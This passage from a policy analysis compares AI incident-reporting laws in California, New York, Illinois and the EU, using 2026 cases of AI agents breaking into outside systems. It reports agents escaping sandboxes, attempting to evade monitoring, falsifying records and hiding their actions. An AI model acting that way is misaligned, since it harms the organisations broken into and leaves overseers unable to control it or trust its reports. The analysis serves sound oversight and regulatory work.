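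New York and Illinois use the same definition but allow only 72 hours to report. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) directs reports to a state office, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* directs them to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. In both states, the 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a company can't postpone its report by continuing to investigate.

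All three states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million in California and at $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois.

The reports can be brief. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too, so the researchers who traced OpenAI's agents to the German wiki could have sent one.

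### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The wording appears in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). (The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, on which the European Commission (2025) drafted separate guidance.)

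A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined, but "serious harm to property" gives regulators more discretion than a billion-dollar threshold does.

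Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Other incidents have deadlines of up to 15 days. Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that developers must report an incident once they reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm.

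The five-day category fits poorly with the Act, whose definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include them. That guidance isn't binding, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the internal prototype that ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The American state laws do cover internal models, but they require reports only when the consequences are extreme.

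OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation could clarify whether OpenAI had a duty to report at all.

### Ordinary breach notification

Under European data protection law, an organisation must tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must tell them as well. Every American state has its own law on notifying residents whose sensitive data has leaked.

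| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | A state office |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
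| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including a suspected one | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| EU data protection law | Breach of personal data | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection regulator; affected people if the risk is high |

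Breach laws require whoever holds the data to report a breach, which is sensible because the intruder is usually a criminal who won't report it. An AI developer whose system breaks into another company is different, because it has transcripts of the break-in and regulators can easily find it. Yet breach laws don't require the developer to report the break-in unless the data was in its care.

This leaves a gap when the victim hasn't noticed the break-in. If an agent copied customers' invoices from Pell's and left no obvious trace, Pell's could not notify anyone until the developer called. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July were in this position. The reporting sections of the state laws and the AI Act don't close the gap, because they direct developers to report to the authorities and don't mention the victim.

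### Why near misses fall outside the AI laws

A rule that requires companies to report only serious harm will leave out near misses, even though luck can determine whether harm occurs. The systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package apparently all belonged to security companies. If a hospital had installed it and a patient had been hurt, Anthropic might have had to report the incident, even though the model would have done the same thing.

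California's billion-dollar threshold is also very high for a cyberattack. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If a single incident had cost 100 organisations $5 million each, the total would be $500 million, half the threshold.

The remaining category covers deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the category's conditions to the Hugging Face attack. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that a test of hacking skill was arguably not designed to provoke deception. They were less sure about the condition of "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the attack had caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

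They wrote in July, before the outside inquiry reported in August that some agents had tried to evade monitoring or falsify records. That finding strengthens the case for deception but does less to meet the requirement about catastrophic risk, so the answer is probably still no.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often has to investigate an incident to know whether the law requires a report, when the report should prompt the investigation. Without investigating, the company often can't tell whether a model deceived it or what the incident implies about future risk.

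High thresholds spare companies paperwork and protect a small state office from trivial reports. A 2024 California bill would have required wider incident reporting, but the governor vetoed it and legislators later passed the narrower version, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review. However, the stated purpose of the law that passed is to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and according to the California Assembly's analysis, it would track "severe or high-risk events". The law's definition covers severe events well enough but misses many that were only high-risk.

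### Five incidents and their delays

In the table below, "discovery" is the day the company behind the agent learned of the break-in, and "publication" is the day the public learned whose agent it was. Constantin says Irregular told the developers about their cases in late July, so Google knew by then at the latest. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Break-in | Discovery | Victim told | Publication |
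|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July, after finding the break-in itself | 21 July |
| Anthropic's January case | January, day unknown | August, day unknown | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Google's three cases | May, days unknown | By late July | Date unknown | 18 September |
| RubyGems | 11 May | Unknown | No notice reported by September | September, by outside researchers |
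| McKinsey | 28 February | 28 February | 1 March | 9 March |

The delays follow from these dates. Where only the month is known, the figures give the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Incident | Break-in to discovery | Discovery to notice | Discovery to publication | Break-in to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day | 10 days |
| Anthropic's January case | 182 to 242 days | Up to 39 days | 9 to 39 days | 221 to 251 days |
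| Google's three cases | Up to 3 months | Unknown | At least 7 weeks | 110 to 140 days |
| RubyGems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 4 months |
| McKinsey | Same day | 1 day | 9 days | 9 days |

Anthropic took at least six months to find its January case, and then published it within six weeks. All the legal deadlines run from discovery or awareness, so none would have shortened those six months. A company that searches its transcripts carefully takes on more reporting duties than one that doesn't. A reporting rule therefore needs to require companies to look for incidents. Of the rules above, the EU code comes closest to this, because its signatories must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report incidents. That might have helped in the RubyGems case, where security firms discussed the packages publicly in May but nobody is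 known to have connected them to OpenAI until September.

#### Which rules would have applied?

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, well within every deadline. A stricter deadline would therefore have changed nothing, but a requirement to report escapes by AI agents might have. On 27 June OpenAI's staff learned that agents were using Artifactory as a route to other systems. If OpenAI had been required to report that kind of escape within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in. A report to a state office would not by itself have stopped the run, but someone senior at OpenAI would probably have had to read it first. That could have mattered, because OpenAI's leaders were still unaware of the message board a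 week after the alarm.

In the January case, the model read one person's personal information on an outside machine. The machine's owner may have had to give notice of the breach once Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic probably did not have to report the incident under California's law, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt to conceal anything.

Google's cases show the clearest gap in these laws. If Gemini retrieved nothing, as Google says, neither Google nor the victims had much to report under any of them.

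If the agents stole users' keys, RubyGems' operators might have had duties under breach law, though a key to a software library doesn't always count as personal data.

In the McKinsey case, the AI laws didn't apply to CodeWall unless it had trained its own frontier model, and it followed the custom for reporting flaws. McKinsey might have had to notify a European regulator by 4 March, because CodeWall says its agent read employees' search histories. That depends on whose histories it read and whether the access put those employees at risk.

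The Australian Medicare case shows what can happen when a company sets its own deadline. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before its internal investigation finished. The New York and Illinois laws would not allow a company to delay reporting until its investigation was finished, but they cover only incidents that meet their definition.

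### What incident databases can show

Public databases already collect AI incidents, including ones that no law requires anyone to report. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news articles. Its page on Meta's breach, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing*, classes the event as an "incident", the category for harm that has happened, although it also reports no damage. California's law would almost certainly not count the event as an incident.

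A database like this helps people find precedents. An engineer setting up a hacking test could search for earlier tests that reached the internet by mistake and learn to check the test's internet connection before starting. Researchers can also compare causes and see which kinds of organisation are harmed.

The entries are less reliable on details. A language model wrote the OECD's summary, which refers to a "misconfigured AI model", but according to Meta, Irregular had misconfigured the test environment. Anyone counting causes from such summaries would record a fault in the model rather than in the test's set-up. The explanation for the classification also calls the event an "attempted" attack, although the model got in.

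Incident counts are even less reliable. Irregular says the breaches at four developers were one issue, so a database could fairly record one incident, four, or one for each company broken into. Databases based on news reports also include only incidents that someone has made public. They don't record how many runs went well, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them.

Outsiders can learn much more about incidents when they have access to private records. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping sandboxes or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report, which came out two months before the Hugging Face attack made such behaviour front-page news.

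### Bills, pledges and promises

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would also require developers to report 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a loss of control, or a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its abilities or actions from monitoring.

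That is much broader than California's. But the duty would apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The bill names the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, yet its reporting rule would probably exclude both that attack and the break-ins from Irregular's exercises, because they began in structured tests. The mismatch may be because the draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had published an account of the attack.

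An exception for tests makes some sense, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to learn about it and shouldn't have to report every time they succeed. But the exception should end once an agent enters a system that belongs to somebody outside the test, because the owner has the same problem whether or not the developer was running an evaluation.

Companies have also made voluntary pledges. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines and that Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta are two of the four developers with breaches in Irregular's tests. Shared alerts could still be valuable, because a warning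 about one supplier's open connection might reach other customers in days. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta.

Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". That would be better than deciding case by case, as Google seems to have done, and outsiders could hold Anthropic to its published criteria. But Anthropic would write the criteria itself and could change them. Outsiders would also find it hard to know about an incident that Anthropic had wrongly left out.

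Fischer and Presta are right that companies currently decide how, when and what to report, and that governments have begun to object. But they go too far when they write that companies mostly "bear no responsibility" for agents that break out and hack, because victims and states can bring civil claims that don't require proof of intent.

### Choices in designing a rule

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looked at incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identified seven ways in which the systems differ, including who reports, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. A system can require reports of serious events and accept voluntary reports of others. The incidents of 2026 inform several of these choices.

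#### Harm or near miss?

In *AI near misses*, Tsipursky argues that Australia should collect reports of AI near misses, as it already does in aviation, healthcare and workplace safety. The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports. AI companies were reportedly examining tens of thousands of episodes in 2026, and an office that received a form about each would soon stop reading them.

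The number of reports depends on what triggers the duty to report. In Anthropic's wider search, 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access, but the company found only four incidents as serious as a break-in. A rule that covered any internet access would be useless, while one that covered entry into other people's systems would have produced four reports. Including sandbox escapes would increase the number, but probably not beyond what an office could handle. California alleges more than 80 escapes by OpenAI's agents, which would be between one and two a week if spread over a year.

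Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report what is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability or a security failure. They add that a broad requirement is reasonable when reports can be as short as the state laws allow. Their principle is good, but companies would find it hard to apply and easy to dispute. It is easier to check whether an agent entered a system without the system owner's permission, although the German wiki case shows that even this can be unclear.

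Smaller events could go into a periodic summary. Large developers in California already have to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They could attach a list of near misses to it. Regular summaries would also spread out the work, letting staff deal with an urgent incident before writing about it at length.

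#### Confidential or public?

California, New York and Illinois all exempt critical safety incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), California's reports will go to legislators and the governor, perhaps with trade secrets blacked out, but the law permits officials to pass them on without requiring it. From 2027, California must publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information. New York will start in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

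Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to admit something embarrassing, and it protects victims whose systems are still vulnerable. But a yearly total would come far too late to warn other developers about an open connection at a shared supplier. It might not be very anonymous either, because only a few companies train models this large, and disguising the companies could mean removing the useful details.

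Outsiders also found things that the companies hadn't disclosed, such as the activity on the German wiki. Arnold and Llerena credit public discussion with raising many of the best questions about Hugging Face. A confidential first notice, followed by a public account once the immediate danger has passed, would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. The public account needs a deadline because it may otherwise never appear.

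#### Protection from penalties

A company's lawyers have good reason to worry about a detailed report. California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own statements, and a company that publishes nothing gives its opponents less to quote. Arnold and Llerena likewise argue that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to companies that cooperate than to those that don't.

Making reports compulsory removes some of this disadvantage, because companies would then be penalised for staying silent. According to act legal, reporting a serious incident under the EU rules is also not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies modest protection, since a victim's lawyer could still try to use the facts in the report.

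The American aviation system goes further and normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that crews report promptly. An AI rule could waive fines for an unintended break-in that the developer reports on time. It should not cancel the victim's right to compensation, since the victim didn't agree to the waiver. It also should not protect a company that saw a clear warning and carried on, because companies could then avoid fines for recklessness by reporting promptly.

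If companies must report what their safety checks find but don't have to run the checks, they have a reason to skip them. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for risk assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that check most thoroughly aren't put at a disadvantage.

#### The victim's say

A developer should notify victims first, because they may still be exposed. Anthropic tried to do this in July, but it had not reached all of them when it published. Developers should have to try contacting someone who can act, such as a security contact, before using a general inbox.

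The victim should also be able to correct mistakes and ask for time to close a security hole. It is reasonable to delay technical details for that purpose, but not to suppress the whole incident. If an agent breaks into Pell's through its supplier's software, Pell's might prefer that nobody hears about it, but every other shop using that software needs to know.

A developer can usually describe what its agent did without naming the victim, and should let the victim decide whether to be named. Breach law will override the victim's preference if its customers' data has leaked and they need to be told.

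#### How much technical detail?

A report can help attackers if it explains how to exploit a flaw that others haven't fixed. The way to avoid this is to send those details to the software's maker and the authorities, but leave them out of the public version until a fix is available.

Most of what outsiders needed to know about the Hugging Face incident would not have helped an attacker. Arnold and Llerena list questions that they and others wanted OpenAI to answer: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressure the instructions put on the models, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. If OpenAI had answered the last question honestly in July, it would have revealed the alarm of 27 June, which it did not disclose until late August.

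California's form includes none of these questions, and OpenAI's first statement had more than enough information to complete it. Under the EU code, a company should report the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. A company can't know all of that within five days, so the code's sequence of a quick notice, regular updates and a final report makes sense.

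#### Who investigates?

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would establish what happened, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR suggests investigators could retrain a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

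A full investigation would be expensive, especially if it involved retraining a large model, so there is good reason to reserve it for a few incidents. METR is also not wholly disinterested, because it does this kind of work and depends on developers for access.

American AI laws don't yet provide for an investigator with the legal power to examine a developer without its invitation. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but according to Newsroom America, current AI laws don't let governments compel a company to answer questions about a lesser incident. States have relied on consumer protection law instead. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on safety plans and public reports, which is different from investigating why an agent broke into another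 company's database.

The EU's AI Office is better placed, because the Commission can request information and access to models. It could hire researchers with METR's skills and give them access that OpenAI could not limit in the same way. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack will be the first real test, unless OpenAI persuades it that the Act never covered the attack.
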